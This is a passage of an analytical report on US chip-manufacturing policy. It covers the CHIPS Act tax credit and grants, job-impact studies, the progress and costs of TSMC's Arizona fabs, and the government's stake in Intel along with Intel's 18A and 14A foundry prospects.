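Suppose a company spends $20 billion on a fab and $16 billion of that qualifies for the credit. The table shows its total federal subsidy with no grant, with a grant at Lutnick's 4 percent, and with a grant at the earlier median of 14.2 percent.

| | Credit at 25% | Credit at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | $4.0 billion (20%) | $5.6 billion (28%) |
| Grant of $0.8 billion | $4.8 billion (24%) | $6.4 billion (32%) |
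| Grant of $2.84 billion | $6.8 billion (34%) | $8.4 billion (42%) |

The percentages are shares of the full $20 billion, before any tax on the grant. The credit is worth more than the grant in every case. A company with a small grant and the new credit gets $6.4 billion, nearly as much as the $6.8 billion it would have received with a typical grant and the old credit. The 2025 changes therefore moved much of the subsidy from negotiated awards, which come with milestones, to a credit that any eligible builder can claim.

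### How much more an American fab costs

The Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2020 that building a fab in the United States and running it for ten years cost about 30 percent more than in Taiwan or South Korea. The Senate Commerce Committee put the overseas cost advantage at 25 to 40 percent in 2022 and attributed as much as 70 percent of the difference to foreign subsidies, according to Frazier & Deeter's *Manufacturing Tax Credit Signed Into Law*. But TechInsights calculated in 2025 that TSMC spends less than 10 percent more to process a wafer in Arizona than in Taiwan, mainly because machines make up over two-thirds of the cost and are priced about the same everywhere.

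To compare these estimates with the subsidy, suppose the $20 billion fab also costs $2 billion a year to run, for a total of $40 billion over ten years.

| Estimate | Extra cost of the US fab | Covered by the 35% credit | Covered by credit and median grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechInsights | Under $3.6 billion | All | All |
| Boston Consulting Group | $9.2 billion | 61% | 91% |
| Senate Commerce Committee | $10–16 billion | 35–56% | 53–84% |

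The credit is more than enough without a grant if TechInsights is right, but even the two together fall short if the older estimates are right. TechInsights' estimate deserves more weight for TSMC because it describes a fab that is already running. It may not apply to companies that have less experience or use less of their fabs' capacity. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab would cost AMD 5 to 20 percent more than chips from Taiwan. However, that range reflects TSMC's prices rather than its production costs, and TSMC sets its prices knowing what subsidies it will receive.

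The subsidy also arrives early in a fab's life, while higher running costs continue for as long as it operates. The owner has to find customers who will keep paying more, or accept a lower profit.

### Investment and jobs

Since the act passed, companies have announced more than 160 chip projects in 30 states, worth over $825 billion, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (2026), from the Korean news site iNews24. This total is a poor measure of what the act achieved, because it counts promises, some of which run into the 2030s, and includes projects that the AI boom would have brought anyway.

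Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2026), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, measured how much faster chip jobs grew in counties the act was likely to help than in similar counties. They found a gain of 110 jobs per affected county when they compared counties that already had chip plants with counties that had other high-tech industries. The gain was 180 when they compared counties with fabs, which were due to get most of the money, with counties that had other kinds of chip plants. Scaled up nationally, the gains are about 15,000 to 16,000 jobs in chipmaking and another 15,000 to 30,000 in construction and supplying industries. They found mixed evidence on whether total employment in these counties rose at all.

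In *Where the CHIPS Fall*, Wu and Liu studied Maricopa County, Arizona, where TSMC and Intel have promised to invest about $300 billion. For each industry, they chose 40 other counties with similar employment and weighted them so that their combined employment tracked Maricopa's before TSMC broke ground in 2021. By 2025, Maricopa had 26,500 more jobs than this comparison predicted. Most of the gain was in construction, wholesale trade and technical services. Chip manufacturing showed no measurable gain, because Intel was cutting jobs while TSMC hired more than 3,000 people.

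Wu and Liu estimate that each job cost about $550,000 in federal grants, or close to $1 million with tax credits. Earlier studies of government stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. The cost should fall as more fabs open, since less than a quarter of the promised investment had been made by the end of 2025, but it will probably stay high because a fab needs about six times as much capital per worker as the average factory. The study's main weakness is that TSMC started construction just as the economy was recovering from the pandemic, and Maricopa may have recovered differently from the comparison counties for reasons unrelated to TSMC.

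The Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, had predicted 43,000 permanent jobs, each costing about $185,000 a year, twice the average salary in the industry (The Daily Reporter, 2025). This annual cost is not comparable with the Arizona total. Congress passed the act mainly to make the chip supply safer, so the amount of leading-edge production it adds outside Taiwan is a better test than the cost per job, though both figures make the act look like a poor jobs program.

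Commerce expects the leading-edge projects it funds to raise the American share of the world's leading-edge logic capacity from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030. ITIF's *US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025) cites a forecast of 28 percent by 2032 for logic below 10 nanometers, a narrower group of nodes than TrendForce's forecast for 2030 covers. None of these forecasts isolates the act's effect, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it. Commerce's forecast also counts Intel's fabs, which no longer have milestones to meet and may wait years for customers.

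### Fabs that companies might have built anyway

Critics say that taxpayers paid for factories that companies already planned to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started construction in April 2021, more than a year before the act became law, but still won $2.9 billion for that fab. Samsung also announced its Taylor fab before the act became law, in November 2021.

Companies could anticipate the subsidies, so the dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Federal officials had been negotiating with chipmakers since before TSMC's announcement. Erten and colleagues found that hiring began to rise around June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier version of the bill. According to local media, GlobalFoundries waited for the act to pass before it submitted plans for a second New York fab. If Congress had refused to pay, some of these companies might have slowed or stopped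 their projects, and companies would have had less reason to trust future promises of subsidies.

The objection is stronger now that demand is so high. TSMC has moved its second Arizona fab forward from 2028 to 2027, and an executive cited AI demand as the reason. For newer awards to makers of materials and equipment, Commerce considers whether a project needs the money to be viable. The tax credit has no such test, so a memory maker with a gross margin above 80 percent gets the same 35 percent credit as a struggling newcomer.

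The Congressional Budget Office expected the act's tax provisions to cost about $24 billion. But if companies built all $825 billion of announced projects and 80 percent of the spending qualified, the tax credit would cost $231 billion at the current rate. The actual cost will be lower because companies will cancel some projects and start others too late to qualify.

*CHIPS Act Tax Credit* (Michel 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that Congress should let the credit expire on schedule and so stop subsidizing data centers and the AI build-out. In November 2026, Republican Senator John Cornyn of Texas and Democratic Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the credit's construction deadline by five years. SEMI, the industry's trade association, has lobbied Congress to expand the credit to cover chip design and materials. Pat Gelsinger argues that tariffs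 give companies a reason to build in America while the credit makes it affordable, so neither can replace the other.

A lapse in the credit would hurt projects that companies have announced but not started, which probably include several of TSMC's later Arizona fabs. It would not affect fabs already under construction. A company that expects the credit to end also has a reason to break ground early and build slowly. A long extension would remove the reason to rush, but it would also subsidize many fabs that would have been profitable without the credit.

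### Delays, conditions and packaging

Polar Semiconductor received the first final award in September 2024, 25 months after the act became law. Commerce spent much of that time checking companies' finances, customers and foreign ties, which was reasonable given that single awards run to billions of dollars. TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab, and Korean and American trade media suggested that Samsung had slowed down for the same reason. Other problems also caused long delays. TSMC could not find enough workers to install equipment, Micron needed permission to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands, and Intel lacked customers for its Ohio fab.

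The Biden administration also asked applicants about childcare, small and disadvantaged suppliers, and investment in local communities. Critics said it was adding social goals to a national security program. Some of these requirements came from Congress, which made commitments to workers and communities a condition of eligibility, and childcare can help a fab hire in a tight labor market. Nobody has measured how much delay the extra conditions caused. The Trump administration has relaxed some of them but now requires companies to negotiate over shares.

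Packaging limits the supply of accelerators but received little of the money. Amkor, SK Hynix, the substrate maker Absolics and Intel's New Mexico plant together received about $1.4 billion in direct funding, less than 5 percent of the total as of July 2025. A packaging plant costs far less than a fab, so the small share is not in itself a mistake, but the cuts to packaging research are harder to defend. Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University in January 2025. By July 2026 it had canceled one award and was still deciding what to do with the other two. Later that month, it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million in new funding, including $140 million for Multibeam's packaging technology, according to 钛媒体's *美国将向7家科技公司提供8.74亿美元研发资金，并取得其少数股权* (2026).

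### State incentives

States also offer money. *Texas' bite of the microchip industry is growing* (Cobler, 2026) reports that Texas has put more than $1.5 billion into incentives for the chip industry since 2023. In September 2025, the state granted Samsung $250 million for its Taylor project, in addition to the federal award.

Texas has no corporate income tax to waive, so its other main tool is property tax. A 2023 law allows the state to exempt half of a large new factory's value from school operating taxes for ten years. At a tax rate of about 0.65 percent, a $20 billion fab would save at most $65 million a year, or $650 million over the decade. The actual saving would be smaller because chipmaking machines lose value quickly. Even the maximum is only about 3 percent of the fab's cost, on top of the federal subsidy.

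New York has offered much more, with up to $5.5 billion in state incentives for Micron over 20 years. Such offers can decide which state gets a fab, but the country gains nothing if Texas outbids Arizona for a plant that would have come to America anyway. State money can also replace federal money, because Commerce counted state aid when it calculated how large a grant each project needed. A generous state may therefore have saved the federal government money without making the fab any more likely to be built.

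## TSMC's factories in Arizona

TSMC operates one advanced fab in the United States, on a campus in north Phoenix, Arizona. The fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024. TSMC is installing machines in a second fab and has started building three more, the latest on December 4, 2026.

### From one fab to five

TSMC announced the project in May 2020 as a single fab that would cost $12 billion through 2029, make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometer process and employ about 1,600 people. Construction began in April 2021, and TSMC planned to start production in 2024. In December 2022, when President Biden visited to mark the arrival of the first machines, TSMC raised its total planned spending to $40 billion and switched the first fab to 4-nanometer chips. It also said it had begun building a second fab, for 3-nanometer chips, which it hoped to open in 2026.

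TSMC soon delayed both dates. In July 2023, it postponed the first fab to 2025 because it could not find enough workers experienced in installing chipmaking machines. It wanted to bring in several hundred technicians from Taiwan, but a local pipefitters' union asked members of Congress to block their visas. The union accused TSMC of blaming American workers for its own mistakes. In December 2023, TSMC and Arizona's building trades council reached an agreement on safety, training and the use of foreign specialists.

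There was friction among the permanent staff too. Some American engineers objected to long hours and being on call at night. In 2024, a group of current and former employees sued TSMC, alleging that it favored Taiwanese staff and Mandarin speakers. TSMC said it hired and promoted people without regard to nationality.

Permits also took time. Wei said in January 2025 that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, and that TSMC had spent $35 million to work out some 18,000 rules for a kind of factory that local officials had never regulated. Construction and installation took about three and a half years, and volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, slightly ahead of the revised date. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* puts the time from groundbreaking to production at nearly five years, compared with about two in Taiwan, but nearly five years is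 closer to the time from the announcement to production.

Since then, demand for AI chips has led TSMC to speed up. It had announced a third fab in April 2024, bringing its total investment to $65 billion (TSMC 2024). In March 2025 it added $100 billion for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center. It broke ground on the third fab that April, earlier than planned, after talks with the US government about faster permits, according to Phoenix Business Journal (2025). By July 2025, customers had booked all of the campus's capacity through the end of 2027 (SiliconANGLE 2025).

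TSMC bought a second large piece of land nearby in January 2026 and added another $100 billion to its plans in July. The fifth fab is the first on the new land, which TSMC calls its South Campus. The two sites together cover 2,000 acres, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

### $265 billion or $365 billion

At the groundbreaking in December, Wei said TSMC was investing an additional $100 billion, and President Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC then explained that Wei meant the $100 billion he had announced in July, and that its official investment remained $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). When Reuters asked about the difference, a White House official repeated the $365 billion figure. The White House used it again in a press release the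 next day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026).

TSMC's figure is almost certainly right, because TSMC is spending the money and the US Department of Commerce reached the same total in July by adding $100 billion from 2025 and $100 billion from 2026 to the original $65 billion. The White House appears to have counted the last $100 billion twice. Even the lower figure is planned spending with no deadline.

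The job figures also differ. The White House promises more than 100,000 direct jobs. TSMC expects 18,000 employees on the campus, 40,000 construction jobs over many years and 20,000 indirect jobs, for a total of 78,000.

### What stage each fab has reached

A fab sells nothing until several years after groundbreaking. TSMC has to finish the building, install hundreds of machines and adjust them until they consistently make working chips. Customers then test their own designs on the new production line.

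| Fab | Process | Construction began | Building finished | Machines | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | April 2021 | 2022 | From December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | N3 | 2022 | 2025 | Arriving since autumn 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | April 2025 | Not yet | From September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early 2026 | Not yet | No date | No date |
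| Fifth | Not announced | December 2026 | Not yet | No date | No date |
| Sixth | Not announced | Not yet | Not yet | No date | No date |

TSMC has changed the date for the second fab several times. It delayed the date from 2026 to 2027 or 2028 and later settled on 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027, and in October it narrowed that to the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of its earnings call. The date for machines in the third fab comes from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

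The first fab took about three and a half years from groundbreaking to volume production, and the second will have taken almost five. At those rates, the fifth would start volume production between the middle of 2030 and late 2031.

### Yields and profits

Many people in the industry doubted that an American fab could match Taiwan's yields. In the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the Arizona fab's defect density was "almost equal to Taiwan." TSMC does not publish yields, so outsiders cannot verify his claim, but its customers see their own results and keep ordering more.

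The late start made good yields easier to achieve in Arizona. Engineers in Taiwan had been running the 4-nanometer process for almost three years before production began in Arizona, so they had already found most of its faults. The second fab will have the same advantage with 3-nanometer chips. Good yields in Arizona therefore show that TSMC can copy a finished process abroad, but not that it could develop a new one there.

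The fab's profits have been uneven. TSMC's Arizona subsidiary lost about NT$14 billion in 2024, when it had large costs and hardly any sales. It made its first quarterly profit in early 2025 and earned NT$4.2 billion, or about $140 million, in the second quarter. In the third quarter its profit fell to NT$41 million. That September, a power failure at a plant owned by gas supplier Linde cut off the fab's industrial gases, and TSMC had to scrap wafers. The cost of preparing the later fabs probably also reduced the profit. By July 2026, Chen reported, the first fab was ramping up production and contributing to TSMC's profits.

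A profitable fab can still lower TSMC's average margin if it earns less on each wafer than the fabs in Taiwan. TSMC expects its newer foreign fabs, including those in Japan and Germany, to reduce its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026. On third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion, that is about $930 million a quarter. TSMC expects the reduction to grow to 3 or 4 points as more American fabs open. With a gross margin of 66 percent, it can easily afford this for now, but the cost would be harder to bear if demand fell and the new fabs ran below capacity.

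### How far Arizona is behind Taiwan

The simplest measure of the lag is the time between volume production of the same process in Taiwan and in Arizona.

| Process | Taiwan | Arizona | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| N4 | Early 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | About 2.75 years |
| N3 | Fourth quarter of 2022 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4.75 years |
| N2, on the likely schedule | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Late 2028 | About 3 years |
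| N2, on TSMC's official schedule | Fourth quarter of 2025 | By the end of 2029 | Up to 4 years |

The likely schedule for N2 assumes that machines arrive at the third fab in September 2027, as Chen reported, and that TSMC then needs about a year. The second fab is on a similar timetable. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025) says that preparing the production lines can take up to a year after the machines are installed. TSMC's target is still the end of the decade, although SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment* reports that Wei said in October 2025 that he wanted to bring 2-nanometer production to Arizona sooner.

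Arizona's lag behind Taiwan has not shrunk yet. The first Arizona fab makes N4 chips, and N4 is an improved version of N5, which went into production in Taiwan in the second quarter of 2020. Measured from N5, the first fab was 4.5 years behind, about the same as the second will be with N3. The lag appears to grow sharply between N4 and N3 only if it is measured from N4's own start in Taiwan. The lag will shrink if the third fab opens on time, but TSMC has yet to install any machines there.

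Arizona might start making 2-nanometer (N2) chips in 2028, but it would still be about a generation behind Taiwan, where TSMC plans to start volume production of the next generation, A14, that year. TSMC also intends to make A14 chips in Arizona but has not said when. Taiwan's government could enforce such a gap through its rule on the newest nodes, but so far the time it takes to build and equip an American fab has kept Arizona behind anyway.

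Arizona's lag behind Taiwan is much shorter for AI accelerators, because Nvidia does not use the newest process. Its Blackwell chips went into volume production in Taiwan in late 2024, and TSMC finished the first Arizona wafer for them about a year later, in October 2025. Nvidia began shipping Rubin, its first 3-nanometer accelerator, in 2026. If TSMC starts making Rubin dies in the second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, they will again arrive about a year after those from Taiwan.

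### Arizona's share of TSMC's output

TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes in Arizona, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. In the third quarter of 2026, processes of 5 nanometers and below brought in 69 percent of its wafer revenue. If wafers account for about 87 percent of its total revenue, and packaging and other services for the rest, these processes earned about $28 billion.

If the Arizona fab made 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month (the 2020 plan called for 20,000) and TSMC sold each for $18,000, the fab would bring in $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a quarter, or 4 to 6 percent of TSMC's revenue from these processes. The fab makes no 3-nanometer or 2-nanometer wafers, which already bring in 41 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue.

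TSMC expects the completed campus to have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer processes. That figure dates from the plan for six fabs, four of which would use these processes. If four fabs are 30 percent of the total, TSMC's capacity elsewhere equals about nine fabs of the same size. Three extra fabs in Arizona would raise the American share to 43 percent if nothing else changed, but only to 33 percent if TSMC also added five in Taiwan.

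The second case is more realistic. In January, Wei told analysts that most of TSMC's new capacity was going to Taiwan, and in July the company said it was building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs there. Wei also said he worried about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for the expansion. A power shortage could push more of it abroad.

The 30 percent figure also excludes older processes that AI chips will probably still use. If 2-nanometer and newer processes made up half of TSMC's capacity at 5 nanometers and below, and Arizona had 30 percent of that half and 10 percent of the other, its overall share would be 20 percent. That would be enough to keep some American customers supplied during a crisis in Taiwan, but most would still face a severe shortage.

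### What TSMC makes there for Apple, AMD and Nvidia

Apple is the Arizona fab's first and largest customer. According to GeekRadar, it expects to get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026 for products including iPhones, iPads and Apple Watches. If these were all phone chips of 1 square centimeter, TSMC could get about 540 good chips per wafer and would need about 15,000 wafers a month. Watch chips are smaller, so Apple probably needs fewer wafers than that, but it may well use half of the fab's capacity or more.

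AMD has so far used Arizona for server processors. It has tested and approved fifth-generation EPYC processors made there and plans to make the sixth generation there on the 2-nanometer process (AMD 2026). AMD already sells the sixth generation, and Arizona is unlikely to make 2-nanometer chips before late 2028, so these processors will no longer be new when production starts. AMD also plans to use the A14 process in Arizona for products it has not named. It has not announced plans to make its Instinct AI accelerators there.

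Nvidia has disclosed less about its orders and has not published how many Blackwell wafers TSMC has made there since the first. Jensen Huang praised the expansion at the December groundbreaking but did not say what TSMC would make there for Nvidia.

Nvidia would need only part of one fab to make the main dies for its current Rubin shipments. The 72,000 Rubin GPUs it ships each month contain 144,000 of these dies. If 60 dies fit on a wafer and half of them work, that takes 4,800 wafers a month, less than a quarter of what TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab. The second fab could therefore probably make them all if TSMC gave them priority over phone chips. Apple and other customers would object, and Nvidia would still need packaging and memory from Asia.

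### What Arizona still needs from Taiwan

TSMC develops new processes in Taiwan and transfers them to Arizona once they work. Wei said in July that developing a process such as A14, building the fabs and reaching high output takes five to seven years. The research center that TSMC plans in Phoenix could make Arizona less reliant on Taiwan, depending on the work TSMC does there. If the center improves processes already in use, it would help the local fabs raise their yields, but it would need its own pilot line and thousands of experienced engineers to replace Taiwan's research.

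The Arizona fab has also relied on Taiwanese staff. In mid-2024, about half of its 2,200 employees had come from Taiwan, and TSMC had sent hundreds of its American engineers there for a year or more of training. The share of local staff should rise as they gain experience. But TSMC wants 18,000 employees on the campus, and each new fab will need people who have started up a fab before.

Supplies are another weakness. Wei said in January 2025 that chemicals cost about five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, and that TSMC found it cheaper to ship sulfuric acid from Taiwan to Los Angeles and truck it to Phoenix. Several chemical and gas companies have since expanded in Arizona. The Linde power failure showed that a nearby supplier can also stop a fab if the fab has no backup. The campus is in a desert, and TSMC plans to finish a water recycling plant in 2028 that will let it reuse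 at least 90 percent of its water.

Customers could not quickly move their orders to Arizona in an emergency. A design that works on TSMC's 4-nanometer process in Taiwan should work on the same process in Arizona, but the customer first has to test finished chips from the Arizona line. That can take months for a server chip, and longer if the chips have to go to Taiwan for packaging. A customer that wants protection against a blockade therefore needs to approve the Arizona line in advance, as AMD has done for its fifth-generation EPYC.

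If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the Arizona fabs could keep making the chips they already produced for as long as their chemicals and spare parts lasted. Producing new designs would be much harder, because TSMC makes most of its advanced masks in Taiwan. But wafers and engineers already in Arizona would be safe, and TSMC could rebuild from there much faster than if it started from nothing.

### A possible campus in Texas

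TSMC is also considering a site in Texas. Wei said in October 2026 that the company had begun to look outside Arizona and had sent a team to Texas, according to Wallstreetcn. The proposed $22.6 billion campus, which TSMC is still evaluating, would not produce chips before 2031.

The 12 facilities in Arizona will cost about $22 billion each on average, so the Texas budget would cover roughly one fab. Building in a second state would make TSMC's US production less vulnerable to a local power failure or water shortage, and Texas already has chip workers at Samsung and Texas Instruments. But TSMC would have to bring in its own experienced staff and suppliers again, which it could avoid by building a seventh fab in Phoenix.

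Over ten years, the Texas property tax break would save TSMC at most about 3 percent of the campus's cost, so land, electricity and customers' willingness to commit to orders for the 2030s will probably matter more.

Wei also disclosed talks about using capacity at Terafab, the chip factory project led by Elon Musk. He said that various arrangements were possible but that TSMC would have to operate any fab it used.

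## Intel and other plans for factories outside TSMC

TSMC's Arizona fabs could keep some American customers supplied during a blockade of Taiwan, but those customers would still depend on TSMC. Reducing that dependence requires another company that can make advanced chips. Intel is the only American company that develops its own leading-edge processes, and since August 2025 the US government has been one of its largest shareholders. Samsung and SpaceX have projects in Texas.

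### How the government got its shares

Intel lost $18.8 billion in 2024, and its factories had hardly any outside customers. It had received only $2.2 billion of its CHIPS Act grant by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest to renegotiate the terms, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive that month. In August, President Trump publicly demanded that Tan resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House on August 11 to defend himself, and Trump later said he had used the meeting to ask for 10 percent of Intel.

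According to court documents from a shareholder lawsuit, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, Commerce Department lawyer David Shapiro then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but said he could not predict the consequences. The directors recorded that they found the proposed terms unattractive, but they approved the deal two days later.

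Intel announced on August 22 that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares, 9.9 percent of the company, for $20.47 each. The $8.9 billion would come from money the government had already awarded Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the Defense Department. Intel still has to deliver the Secure Enclave chips. The government gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion in CHIPS grants it had already paid, or to share in the profits from the factories it had funded.

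Trump said the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The shares were worth $10.7 billion at that day's closing price of $24.80. The government gave Intel $11.1 billion in total, including the earlier $2.2 billion, so Intel gave up nearly as much as it received. Its main gains were getting the money sooner and no longer having to meet construction milestones.

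The stake gives the government no seat on the board and no special access to information, and the government has to vote with the board on most matters. The government also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share within five years, which it can use only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent.

The government's warrant to buy 5% of Intel, about 220 million shares, at $20 each discourages Intel from selling its factories. The deterrent strengthens as the share price rises, because the government's discount grows at the expense of the other shareholders. The discount would have been worth about $1 billion in August 2025 and would be worth about $8 billion at the late November 2026 price of $57.40.

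### Nvidia, SoftBank and the value of the stake

Two companies also bought new Intel shares in 2025. The Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $2 billion a few days before the government's deal, and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in September. Particle News' *intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift q3* describes the new money as a financing cushion for Intel. The table's last column assumes all three investors have kept their shares.

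| Investor | Price per share | Amount invested | Value at $57.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | $20.47 | $8.9 billion | $24.9 billion |
| Nvidia | $23.28 | $5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| SoftBank | $23.00 | $2 billion | $5.0 billion |

Nvidia's investment came with an agreement to develop products together. Intel would design server processors for Nvidia's systems, as well as PC chips that include Nvidia graphics. The deal helped Intel's finances but did not make Nvidia less dependent on TSMC, because Nvidia did not promise to have any of its own chips made in Intel's fabs.

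The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their record closing price in June 2026 and about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). On October 30, Intel's shares fell almost 29 percent, their worst day since 1974. Intel had forecast lower revenue than analysts expected, partly because expensive memory was hurting PC sales and partly because an explosion that killed two workers had shut its fab in Israel, according to *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (TechSpot, 2026).

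Taxpayers still have a paper profit of about $16 billion. That profit is weak evidence that the policy worked, because the share price rose mainly because of demand for the ordinary processors that AI agents use to search, run code and call other programs.

### From a warning about 14A to a commitment

Intel's newest process in volume production is 18A, and the next is 14A. In July 2025, Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it could not win a significant outside customer. Leading-edge development costs billions of dollars a year, and Intel doubted that sales of its own products could pay for another generation. If Intel had stopped, no American company would have been developing leading-edge processes. The warning was the best argument for a rescue, and the government took its stake in Intel a month later.

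A year later, Intel no longer made 14A conditional on a customer. It decided in the second quarter of 2026 to "fully commit" to high-volume production in 2028, according to Intel's *Comments from CEO Lip-Bu Tan and CFO Dave Zinsner* (2026). Trial production of Intel's own chips should start in the second half of 2027. Tan said that 14A had fewer defects and better transistors than 18A had at the same stage.

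Demand for Intel's own processors probably mattered more to this decision than outside orders. Its data center revenue rose 59 percent year over year in the second quarter and 78 percent in the third. In April, Intel told investors that it expected the first outside commitments to 14A designs between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027 (Intel, *1Q2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). By its October results, it had not named a new outside customer that would use 14A in high volume (Blackwood, *Intel's Q3'26 financial results*, 2026). Intel's decision makes 14A much more likely to exist, but gives little indication of whether Nvidia or Google would want to use it.

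Intel is still a very small foundry by outside sales. Its foundry division had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, but only $293 million, or 5 percent, came from outside customers. The rest came from Intel's own product divisions, for their chips. The division lost $2.1 billion. In the third quarter its revenue rose to $6.7 billion, with probably about $0.4 billion from outside customers. That outside revenue would be less than 1 percent of TSMC's revenue that quarter.

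Intel planned to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. Its finance chief, Zinsner, does not expect it to generate any free cash in 2027, when it will be paying for 14A as well as more 18A and Intel 3 capacity, according to 梁 (2026), in *52年来最惨的一天，暴跌28%英特尔冤不冤？*. Intel raised $23 billion by selling shares to the public in 2026. In December, it said it did not need more money but that some foundry customers were considering buying shares or paying in advance, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals*. A prepayment would be better evidence of demand than an expression of interest, because the customer would lose money by going elsewhere.

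### The first outside customer for 18A-P

On November 18, 2026, Tan said at a conference in Austin that Intel had signed its first outside customer for 18A. According to Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, Intel's technology chief, Pushkar Ranade, later said the customer would use 18A-P, an improved version that entered trial production in June. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the order's size or the expected revenue. Some reports have linked Apple to 18A-P for future Mac chips, but neither company has confirmed a deal.

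The word "first" needs caution because Intel had already announced Microsoft as an 18A customer in February 2024 and Amazon that September. In August 2026, the Japanese designer Socionext said it would develop chips on 18A-P. Intel has not explained how the new deal differs from these. An announced deal can be anything from an evaluation to a large production order. The best evidence will be Intel's foundry revenue from outside customers, which should rise well above $300 million a quarter if the new customer is large.

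Intel has also worked with outside designers through RAMP-C, a Defense Department program that helped companies make prototype chips on 18A. The program finished in 2026 (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program*). By making prototypes, designers can learn the process at the government's expense, but they do not have to order anything.

### Yields

In late 2025, Intel's managers did not expect acceptable 18A yields before 2027, but progress has been faster since then. 18A output in the second quarter of 2026 was more than 50 percent higher than in the first quarter and about 25 percent above target. The cost of making Panther Lake, Intel's main 18A laptop processor, fell by roughly half in the first seven months of 2026.

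Tan said in November that 18A yield was "now at 70%" but did not specify which measure he meant, Rojas reported. Outsiders can't judge the figure without knowing the size of the die. If 70 percent of dies of 1 square centimeter (roughly the size of Panther Lake's main die) work, the simple yield model predicts that only about 6 percent of accelerator dies of 8 square centimeters would (0.7⁸). That is far too low, even if designers could rescue some of the defective ones. If Tan meant 70 percent of very large dies, Intel's yield would be excellent. Nvidia could find out by ordering test wafers.

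### Arizona and Ohio

Intel makes 18A chips in volume at its campus in Chandler, near Phoenix, where it opened its fifth high-volume fab in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive. Press reports from late 2025 put the new fab's planned capacity at about 10,000 wafers a week, or more than 40,000 a month, about twice what TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab. Intel has not disclosed how much of the fab it has equipped, and it uses most of the output for its own laptop and server processors.

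The Ohio site is much further behind. Intel announced two fabs near Columbus in January 2022 and hoped to begin production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the first until 2030 or 2031, and in July Tan slowed construction further because he did not want to build ahead of demand. According to *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026), Intel abandoned fabs in three countries and then ran out of capacity. Tan and Zinsner announced in July that most of Intel's higher spending in 2027 will go to its American sites, but they did not mention Ohio. Arizona can add capacity sooner because it already has working fabs, trained staff and suppliers.

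### Why it is hard to move a chip from TSMC to Intel

A chip designer who wants to use Intel's fabs starts with a process design kit, a set of files that describes the manufacturing process to the design software. The kit includes models of transistor behavior and rules for the width and spacing of the wires. Designers can use early versions to compare processes, but not to finish a product, because the rules may still change. Intel completed version 0.5 of the kit for its 14A process by July 2026 and version 0.9 in October.

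The designer also needs ready-made circuits for common jobs, such as connecting the chip to high-bandwidth memory. Specialist firms license these circuits, but each one has to be redesigned and tested for the new process, and a delay in any essential circuit delays the whole chip. TSMC has a large catalog of them because so many companies use its fabs. In July, Intel was still building and validating its catalog for 14A.

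Most TSMC chips get their power through wires on the front of the wafer, among the wires that carry signals. Intel's 18A process puts the power wires on the back, which leaves more room for signals and reduces power losses. But a designer moving a chip from TSMC to 18A has to lay it out again and find new ways to remove heat. TSMC's A16 process will also put power on the back, so designers who move to A16 will have to make a similar change. That could give Intel a chance to compete for their next chips.

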